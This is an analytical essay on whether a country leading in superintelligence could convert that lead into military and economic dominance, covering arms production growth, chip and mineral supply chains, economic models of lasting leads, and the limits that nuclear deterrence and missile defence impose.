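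Arms production has grown quickly when war suddenly raised demand. American production of fighter aircraft grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, doubling about every eight months, and tank production doubled in under six months. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, output of artillery shells in America and Europe doubled about every 16 months. So even without AI, arms production can double within a year when a government takes over car factories and their workers. Industries that start from almost nothing take longer. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with wartime urgency and government money.

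A country can increase military production by converting its civilian industry, but only once. Raising American military spending twelvefold would take it from a little over 3 percent of national output to around 40 percent, about the share the country reached in 1944. A very determined United States could do that without an industrial explosion, but its rivals could also convert their factories.

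The slowest estimate comes from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which models an economy that uses AI only as a tool and one in which AI agents can fully replace workers and researchers. Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions for 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0 percent a year with tools and 5.8 percent with agents. The median difference was only 2.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.8, because a few runs with explosive growth pulled up the average. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times its initial size. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but an economy growing at 5.8 percent a year still takes more than 12 years to double.

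Binder's and Sytsma's estimates differ mostly because they assume different rates of investment. In Sytsma's model, AI agents add labour and ideas, but the economy invests only 20 to 30 percent of its output in new capital, while Binder's robot economy invests nearly all of it. Sytsma's average also includes the years before AI agents can multiply, and he measures the value of output, whereas Binder counts physical goods. Sytsma's model leaves out energy limits, rivalry between states and the disruption of the transition, so it is not cautious in every respect.

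The averages also combine runs on either side of a threshold. In Sytsma's runs, growth barely improved while AI agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they made up more than 90 percent, growth by 2045 was at least 25 percentage points higher than with tools. A state with superintelligence would presumably be in the second group, so RAND's average is a better guide to a slow or partial transition than to the one Davidson and Hadshar have in mind.

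### How long a lead the buildup needs

Suppose the leader makes 20 of the world's 100 units of military output a year and wants to out-produce everyone else combined by three to one. It would have to make 240 units a year, 12 times its present output, which takes about 3.6 doublings. If the others' output stays constant, this would take 43 months at a 12-month doubling time, 11 months at a 3-month doubling time, and about 44 years at RAND's average growth rate.

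If production doubles every year, even the three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive is too short for the leader to outproduce the rest of the world three to one. Binder points out that a two-year head start quadruples production, which would take this leader from 20 units to 80, only matching the rest of the world. If the others then began to grow at the same rate, the two sides would stay level. If production doubled every three months, a one-year lead would be enough, but nobody has shown that factories can copy themselves that fast.

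Rivals would probably increase their output too. Even without superintelligence, they could use weaker AI, convert civilian factories or buy robots. If the leader's output doubles every 12 months and everyone else's every 24, the ratio between them doubles every 24 months, and the wait grows from 43 months to 86.

Existing stockpiles also lengthen the buildup, because armies fight with stored weapons as well as new ones. Suppose each side starts with a stockpile equal to ten years of its current output and scraps nothing. If its output doubles every 12 months, the leader needs 85 months to have three times as many weapons as the others, even if their production never rises.

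| Leader's output doubles every | Months to three-to-one output if others stand still | Months if others double every 24 months | Months to a three-to-one stockpile if others' output stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 43 | 86 | 85 |
| 6 months | 22 | 29 | 47 |
| 3 months | 11 | 12 | 26 |

All of these times start when growth is already under way, so designing the weapons and opening the first factories would add to them. Better weapons would shorten the buildup. If each new weapon were worth four old ones, the leader would need two fewer doublings of output, and 43 months would fall to 19. Three to one is only a benchmark, and defeating one unprepared country might require a much lower ratio.

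### The American starting point

The war with Iran showed how quickly a modern campaign can use up the best weapons. In the 39 days before the ceasefire in April 2026, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs, according to CSIS. American industry had recently been making fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year, so the campaign used more than five years of production. American forces also fired 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 Patriot interceptors, according to CSIS figures that Small Wars Journal reproduced.

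In May, Park expected Tomahawk stocks to return to their pre-war level in late 2030. He expected stocks of interceptors for THAAD, which shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude, to recover by the end of 2029. He thought JASSMs would take a year at most, because the Air Force had ordered hundreds a year for a decade and deliveries were already on the way. In November, Park (2026) still described some stocks in *Munition Inventories* as in good shape, but a few as critically short.

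Estimates of what remains differ because the Pentagon keeps its inventories secret. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimated that the military had used about half its initial stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors and a third of its Tomahawk and JASSM missiles. By November, CSIS thought the military might have fired up to 67 percent of its Patriots, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. Fighting after Park's May estimates would push the recovery dates back further.

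The Iran war worsened an existing shortage of missile-defence weapons. According to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*, the Army's chief of staff, Randy George, warned in December 2025 that stocks would stay dangerously low until 2030. American arms makers had little spare capacity because the Pentagon had urged them after the Cold War to merge or move into other business. By CSIS's count, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five. The remaining firms organised their factories for steady peacetime orders.

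The government is now spending heavily to reverse this. It plans to raise production of the newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, and of THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400. The Patriot plan would double production about every 28 months. At that rate, 3.6 doublings would take more than eight years. Gulf News says solid rocket motors are the biggest constraint. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the war had exposed industrial bottlenecks, according to The New Indian Express' *US announces USD 24.4 bn contract to speed up missile production*.

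New kinds of weapons are also scarce at first, as atomic bombs were in the 1940s. The Army had only about 90 of its new ground-launched Precision Strike Missiles when the war began, because full production had barely started. It fired 40 to 70 of them, according to estimates in Small Wars Journal.

Cheap weapons might avoid some of the delays. The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone to make the LUCAS, which costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles with a 40-pound warhead. One JASSM costs $2.6 million, enough to buy 74 LUCAS drones, which together would carry almost three times as much explosive. But American forces did not have enough of them to match Iran, which fired more than 2,000 drones in the first four days. Experts quoted in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) did not expect low-cost munitions to fix the shortage immediately.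 Cheap drones also cannot intercept ballistic missiles, and CSIS sees no good substitute for the expensive interceptors that can.

The United States starts far behind in making small drones. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Ukrainian officials reported making about 2.2 million in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, while Vladimir Putin put Russian output at about 1.5 million in 2024. Most estimates of American output at the time were below 100,000 a year. If China makes 70 percent of the world's drones, its output is about 11 million, and American output would have to double almost seven times to match it. These counts mix toys and short-range attack drones with aircraft that can cross a country, so they indicate manufacturing capacity better than military strength.

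American spending on autonomous systems is rising. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for them for fiscal year 2026, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. It also has a programme to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones over two years for about $1 billion. That would be a large increase for the United States, but Ukraine already makes more drones than that in a few months.

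### Why China may be better placed to build

China has far more of the industry that an industrial explosion would start from. The figures below are for 2024, except for the construction times.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, by value added | About 28 percent | About 17 percent |
| Share of commercial shipbuilding, by tonnage | More than 50 percent | About 0.1 percent |
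| Electricity generated | About 10,000 terawatt-hours | About 4,400 terawatt-hours |
| Industrial robots installed | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |
| Time to build a new factory | 6 to 12 months | Usually 2 years or more |

A country that starts with a larger share of world arms production needs fewer doublings to out-produce the rest. If each country's share of arms production matched its share of manufacturing, China would need about 2.9 doublings to out-produce the rest of the world three to one, and the United States would need about 3.9. If production doubled every year, China would need about 11 months less than the United States. China also builds factories faster, which could save it another year or more at the start. Together, these advantages could cancel an American lead in AI of one or two years, if China obtained comparable AI at the end of that time.

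Denain and Rivière also describe Chinese manufacturing clusters where robot makers work near their suppliers and customers, so firms can redesign and test parts quickly. Chinese companies are already expanding in precision reducers, a market Japanese firms have long dominated. China's government can hold down consumption to pay for factories more easily than an elected government could, and the country already invests around 40 percent of its output, about twice the American share. For reasons like these, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

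Some of China's advantage may not carry over to weapons. A yard that builds bulk carriers cannot switch to building nuclear submarines in a few months, and experience making vacuum cleaners is of little help in making jet engines. The United States spends far more on its armed forces at market exchange rates, and CSIS notes that China has no recent experience of combat. China's access to advanced chips could also limit how many robots it can control. If superintelligence invented much better production methods, today's factories might matter little, but that would take time, and the first robots would have to be built in existing factories.

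Allied industry offsets much of the American manufacturing shortfall relative to China. Japan, Germany and South Korea together account for about 12 percent of world manufacturing, enough to bring an American-led group roughly level with China. South Korea and Japan also build most of the merchant ships not built in China. These allies would be most useful to the United States during the first few doublings, before its own robots could build what the allies now make.

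## Foreign suppliers and how long an economic lead would last

A state at the start of an industrial explosion would still depend on foreign suppliers. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, the machines that print them from the Netherlands, and many processed minerals from China. If the United States lost these supplies soon after building superintelligence, it would have to replace them while its rivals caught up. Its economic lead would also have to last long enough for it to build an arsenal.

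### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

Economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at the same constant rate, that ratio will stay the same. Davidson expects growth to accelerate during an industrial explosion, because robots can build more robots. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

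He illustrates the effect with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant. The country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.1. At first the larger economy grows at 20 percent a year and the smaller one at 10 percent. After four years the larger country's output is 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10, and the smaller country's is 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67. A lead of 2 to 1 has become 6 to 1, and six months later it is 11 to 1. After five years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

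The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, five years behind. Davidson uses such delays to work out how fast growth must become before one country dominates. If one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, the smaller is about 14 years behind. If it stays 14 years behind while the leader's growth speeds up until its output doubles every two years, the leader ends up seven doublings ahead. It then produces 128 times as much, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

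The calculation assumes that a country's growth depends only on its own output, which has not been true of real economies. Belgium, for example, is smaller than Germany but has not fallen steadily further behind it, because Belgians can buy German machines and use ideas that Germans had first.

### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc three times its size. If everyone had the same AI, then by Davidson's equation, with *k* still at 0.1, American output would grow from 1 to 1.43 in three years and the bloc's from 3 to 30. The American share would fall from 25 percent to less than 5. A country must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others.

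Davidson doubts that the United States could gain most of the world's output by bargaining. If it refused to trade, its share of output would shrink towards zero, so it could not demand deals that raised its share at everyone else's expense. A century of foreign trade has not given it most of the world's output.

A lead in AI might greatly increase a country's share of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8, and thinks a similar rise would take the United States from 25 percent to about 70. He applies the increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the share itself by eight would give an impossible 200 percent. The ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11 of world output, or about 73 percent. By the same method, China, which he puts at 20 percent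 of world output, would reach two thirds.

The British precedent only weakly supports these figures. Britain took four centuries, started from almost nothing, and never came close to half of world output. By the end of that period, Germany and the United States had adopted its technology and overtaken it in some industries. But the United States would need only a little more than a threefold rise to pass half.

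A majority is easier to reach with allies. Davidson gets to 50.5 percent by adding the shares of the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5). That majority would disappear without Britain, although South Korea and Taiwan, which he leaves out, would add about two points.

A bloc with a thin majority of world output would also take a long time to pull far ahead. At 3 percent growth, a bloc with 50.5 percent of output is about eight months ahead of the rest of the world. If output doubled every two years, that eight-month lead would raise the bloc's share to only about 56 percent. For the same lead to give it 99 percent, output would have to double about once a month. The bloc could pull away sooner only by keeping its best AI from the rest of the world.

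### Advanced chips

Davidson's equation also represents output as a single quantity, but growth needs many different products and no country makes them all. He accepts that a sudden end to trade would be costly, and supposes it might cut every country's output to a third. If the United States already had more than half of world output, it would keep that share. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, in which American output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

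His example assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. The other countries could still trade with each other, so they might lose less than the United States. If the United States started with 60 percent of world output, and its output fell by two thirds while everyone else's fell by half, the two sides would end up equal. The loss would also be worse if it affected a product with no substitute, and advanced chips come closest to that.

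Making advanced AI chips takes companies in several countries. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on silicon. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The German firms Trumpf and Zeiss make the laser and the mirrors, respectively, and an ASML plant in San Diego makes the light source. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI processors. It knows how to carry out more than a thousand manufacturing steps with few enough defects to make a profit.

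Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coating for EUV printing and the equipment that applies it, along with about half of the world's silicon wafers. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. American companies design the processors, write much of the design software and make many of the machines for depositing and etching thin layers. The allies would therefore also struggle to make advanced chips without the United States.

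TSMC has been building factories in Arizona since 2021. Chipmakers name each generation of technology after a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026), while Taiwan has moved on to 2-nanometre chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for machines at the third site and for work at the fourth.

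| Arizona factory | Generation | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In volume production |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Building complete and machines going in; volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and newer | Machines due from September 2027; volume production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nanometres or newer | Site preparation had begun by July |
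| Fifth | 2 nanometres or newer | Construction began on 4 December |

TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion on ten chip factories and two packaging plants, but it has given no timetable for the latest additions, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Packaging joins a processor to its memory, and a shortage of packaging capacity is one of the main limits on the supply of AI chips. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, a processor made there may still have to cross the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use it.

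Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona factory in 2026, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). In an emergency, the US government could order the factory to make AI processors instead. A large AI processor needs about eight times as much silicon as a phone chip. If Apple's chips are the size of ordinary phone chips, the same silicon would make at most 12 million large processors, and fewer after defects. That would still be a substantial supply if the United States could also get the memory and packaging the processors need.

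A factory on American soil would protect the United States from a blockade of Taiwan, but not from foreign suppliers refusing to sell to it. The factory would still need Dutch machines and spare parts, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese engineers. The American company Intel's advanced factory in Arizona also uses machines from the Dutch company ASML. Less obvious inputs, such as helium, can also run short. In April 2026 investors asked TSMC about the war in the Middle East because the region supplies much of the world's helium, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). TSMC replied that it had other sources and enough in stock.

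### How superintelligence might replace the suppliers

TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, Focus Taiwan reported. Much of the second stage is spent finding out why chips fail, which a superintelligence might do far faster than engineers can. If it cut that stage to a quarter of its length, the whole process would take 2.25 to 3.5 years instead of three to five. TSMC's Arizona expansion should create more than 21,000 permanent jobs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). AI could guide inexperienced workers through many of these jobs.

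These times assume that ASML will sell its machines. A country without them could use older machines, which print a fine pattern in several passes. China has made 7-nanometre chips this way, with more defects and at higher cost. A superintelligence might find a better method, or design a light source that is easier to build. It would still need people or robots to polish mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre, using equipment that very few companies have.

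The leader might not need new chips straight away, because the processors already in its data centres can run for years. If AI research made software ten times as efficient, the same processors could do ten times as much work. Robots and drones can often use older kinds of chips, which American factories already make. So a chip embargo would probably slow an industrial explosion at first and do more damage later, as processors wore out and millions of new robots needed chips.

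Davidson and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have argued over whether an AI company with a six-month lead could overtake ASML and TSMC without their help. Davidson thinks the company would do better to buy the firms or sell them access to its AI. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. If the leader tried to do without ASML, the runner-up could work with ASML and narrow the lead somewhat.

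Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to find a way to get around ASML if the firm refused to cooperate. It could steal ASML's data, hire away its staff, buy enough shares to take control, or pay its suppliers enough to work for the leader instead. He thinks the leader could then build its own machines in less than six months. He says ASML is about the hardest case, because few other firms are so close to a monopoly.

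Davidson replied that firms like ASML already guard against theft by keeping secrets on offline computers and in employees' heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would still take many months, he argued, because ASML's factories contain many years of those suppliers' output. But he conceded that if the leader could stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, ASML would have nobody else to wait for. He called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

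Davidson has the better case on timing. Six months is very little time to copy machines with more than 100,000 parts, and the finished machines would still need a factory. Kokotajlo may still be right that ASML could not hold out, because a superpower has means of persuasion that a company lacks. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, largely because of American pressure. If the United States can make the Netherlands cooperate, it can get the Dutch machines it needs even if the Netherlands is not a willing ally.

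### Minerals that China processes

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes about 90 percent of those magnets. Most drones and robots have them in their motors. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in military radars. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within two months several Western carmakers had paused production for lack of magnets.

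The main problem with rare earths is refining rather than ore, since the United States has a large mine at Mountain Pass in California. The metals are so alike chemically that refiners have to pass them through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them. Western companies know how to do this but have mostly left it to China, because Chinese refining is cheaper and the work is dirty. Japan began looking for other sources after China cut its supply in 2010. It invested in an Australian mining company and, over roughly a decade, reduced its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

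A determined superpower could move faster than Japan did. It would not need to make a profit, and AI might find simpler ways to separate the metals. Engineers can also design motors without rare earths, as they have for some electric cars, but these motors are usually heavier for the same power. The extra weight matters little in a factory robot but could noticeably shorten a small drone's range. Replacing Chinese minerals therefore looks easier than replacing ASML.

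Minerals pose a different political problem from chips because the supplier, China, is also the rival. The United States would expect to lose Chinese minerals in a conflict however well it treated its allies. Those allies would be the obvious substitute, since Australia has mines and Japan makes most of the magnets that China does not. Without them, the United States would have to build the whole supply chain at home before China stopped selling.

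China, by contrast, controls the minerals but cannot buy EUV machines, and it imports about 70 percent of its oil and most of its iron ore, largely by sea. It would have to make better chips at home and stockpile fuel before it tried to dominate any country that could cut its shipping routes.

### How quickly others could copy the leader

Davidson worries most about the objection from diffusion, the spread of technology to other states. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover. This is partly why Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with thinking time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce.

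Governments have tried to stop technology from spreading before. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt its machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. A foreign government today could buy a robot and take it apart, or train its own AI on an American model's answers.

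Blocking this diffusion would be expensive, because most of it happens through trade that makes both sides richer. Davidson describes an American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory. The AI company earns money, the German firm gets better products, and Germany ends up with the robots, which then build the next generation there. Because so much of the world's industry is already outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place there too, even with a big American lead in AI.

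The American government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income today for a larger share of world output later, and American AI companies would lose customers to Chinese ones. Davidson thinks only a strongly coordinated government would do this. A small group that seized power in a coup might, but an elected government would find it harder to justify shutting out other democracies and making its own citizens poorer.

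Kokotajlo expects diffusion to matter much less. He reckons that if the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers who need a year to take a product apart and copy it would then be copying something long out of date. Leaks would also become rare once AI systems did the research, since no human employee would know enough to give much away.

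Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as much as invention if the copiers had good AI too. He agreed that Germany would probably be too slow if its AI was six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion. But he expects AI progress to slow eventually, at which point Germany's AI would be almost as good. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, Germany could catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the two explosions will overlap, so the leader will be far ahead in factories by then.

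The value of a six-month head start depends heavily on how fast factories multiply. If they double once a year, the leader gets only about 1.4 times the output it would otherwise have had, even if its designs are decades better. If they double every month, it gets 64 times the output. There is more evidence for yearly doubling, so a six-month lead in AI would probably not give the leader an unbeatable lead in production.

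Davidson concludes that a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely candidate to outgrow the rest of the world. It would do this by extending its controls on chip exports into a general refusal to share advanced AI with authoritarian countries. The bloc would start with about half of world output and most of the firms that make advanced chips, and its members could share technology with one another.

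But Davidson also sees why the members might hesitate. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. Only a shared ideology would protect an ally. The United States already produces almost half of the bloc's output, so even if it needed its allies to outgrow the rest of the world, a small rise in its share would then let it outgrow them too.

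A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody yet owns, such as solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought raises the possibility that a country with 90 percent of world output could take most of the solar system's energy before others copied its technology. Other governments would have strong reasons to object, and nobody can yet collect energy in space on anything like this scale.

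### When a head start lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how these forces interact. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, uses the title phrase for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. He compares two blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. In the model, the leader gets a head start of three months to two years, which then fades.

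Better AI is useful in more jobs, so the leader uses AI more widely. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use also raise income, which pays for more hardware. Copying and the follower's own investment tend to narrow the lead.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let *x* be the leader's advantage in quality and *z* its advantage in use, both on a logarithmic scale where zero means equality. One set of values would be:

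yearly change in *x* = −0.2*x* + 0.1*z*

yearly change in *z* = 0.1*x* − 0.2*z*

The −0.2 in each line is the rate at which copying and catch-up shrink the gap, and the 0.1 is the strength of the feedback from the other gap. If *x* and *z* start out equal, both shrink by about 10 percent a year and halve in about seven years. If the feedback is 0.3 instead of 0.1, both grow by about 10 percent a year and double in about seven years. The lead fades if the product of the two catch-up rates, here 0.04, exceeds the product of the two feedback strengths, which is 0.01 with the weaker feedback and 0.09 with the stronger.

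An intelligence explosion changes the first line because the gap in quality then widens by itself. The −0.2 becomes positive, and the lead grows regardless of the feedback from use. Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but a richer leader can also buy more hardware than the follower, so the shortage can end up protecting its lead.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year.

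| Head start | Lead fades, with fast / slow investment | Income gap reaches 100-fold, with fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but still small after 20 years, with the leader only about 30 percent richer on average.

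These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs and should not be read as probabilities. He let the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so he drew them from between 0 and 1. Their product is 0.25 on average, while the product of the catch-up rates is at most about 0.11. The ranges therefore favour lasting leads even without an intelligence explosion, and narrower ones could easily have made fading leads the most common result.

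A more useful finding is that a lead can last without an intelligence explosion. This happened in 82 of the runs with 100-fold gaps, nearly always because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. A shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* applies this to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model seemed to match American ones in January 2025. Copying a model does not give a country the data centres to use it widely. China is good at building infrastructure, so it might gain a lasting lead through hardware without having the best models.

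These leads also take years to become overwhelming. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one, although the fastest case took about three. If a leader needed a gap that large to do without allies, it would still need them for most of that time.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps when there was no intelligence explosion, but only 12 percent when there was one. Restricting where the leader could sell and use its AI did much less. Weaker action taken earlier often worked better than stronger action taken later.

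The model has no allies, no other countries and no explicit trade between the two blocs. It also assumes that income can buy hardware. Sytsma puts the time to build a chip factory at 2.5 to 6.5 years and allows for such delays, but no foreign company in the model can refuse to sell the leader a machine. His results therefore apply best to a leader that has already secured its chips by keeping or replacing its suppliers.

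## Nuclear deterrence as a limit on dominance

A leading state that had secured its chip supply and built an arsenal would still face countries that could destroy its cities. Eight countries besides the United States have nuclear weapons. As long as their deterrents work, invading them would be unsafe even with an army of drones.

### Why a few surviving warheads can be enough

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. To protect this capability, the United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, bombers and submarines, while Britain uses only submarines. Russia and China also carry some missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places, as the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation.

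A few surviving nuclear weapons can deter an attack because they let a country destroy cities without first defeating the army that guards them. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon takes this idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling and uses North Korea as his example. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a great-power ally to be safe from another great power, but North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads but still has not made North Korea give up its arsenal.

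Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can therefore outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome. For example, Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than any American president would to remove him.

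Specialists disagree about how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain an attacker little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, on the reasoning that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A president who thinks this way might use an imperfect ability to disarm a rival, or at least threaten to. AI could therefore weaken a deterrent without destroying it.

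### How superintelligence might disarm a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines sensors that could locate mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the weapons. He also imagines robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar dangers but say only that AI might bring them about.

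Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if Aschenbrenner is right, the first country with such AI would soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and could demand tribute or annex territory. They are unsure whether AI could make other countries' nuclear weapons unusable, partly because the weapons are simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, missiles can fly on 1950s technology, and nobody can hack directly into a weapon that has no network connection.

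Orders to fire have to reach the weapons, so an attacker might target the command system. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help with this. A cyberattack might blind early-warning systems or interrupt orders, giving the attacker time to strike the weapons themselves. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

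Some countries have also prepared to retaliate even if an attack kills their leaders. A British submarine commander who judges that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may order a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system, according to West Point's Modern War Institute.

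Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more recent case for disarming strikes, based on cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He also thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a president more willing to order one.

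Pimpale's figures do not quite support a tenfold cut in costs. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between 31 and 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products. The rest goes to research and office work. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, parts and factory work would also have to become three to five times cheaper. He expects parts to become much cheaper, but that is harder without better robots.

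### The arithmetic of missile defence

A first strike would be less risky for a country that could shoot down whatever survived it. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which the defenders reported stopping 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. More than half of these were slow drones, and American, British and Jordanian aircraft helped shoot them down. By contrast, a warhead fired from Russia or China at the United States would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within 30 minutes.

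Suppose a defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 warheads is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

| Warheads fired | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

Mass-producing interceptors could improve these odds. If each interceptor hits 70 percent of the time and misses are independent, four interceptors per warhead stop about 99 percent of warheads, and ten stop 99.9994 percent. A defender with 10,000 interceptors facing 1,000 warheads would then have a better than 99 percent chance of losing no city. The thousands of interceptors per missile that Aschenbrenner describes would be far more than enough.

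But interceptors share radars, software and assumptions about what a warhead looks like, so a single mistake could make all ten miss. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of a perfect defence above 99 percent. A defence that stopped all 1,000 warheads 99 times out of 100 and none the other time would let through ten on average, the same as the defence in the table, but its failure would leave every city unprotected.

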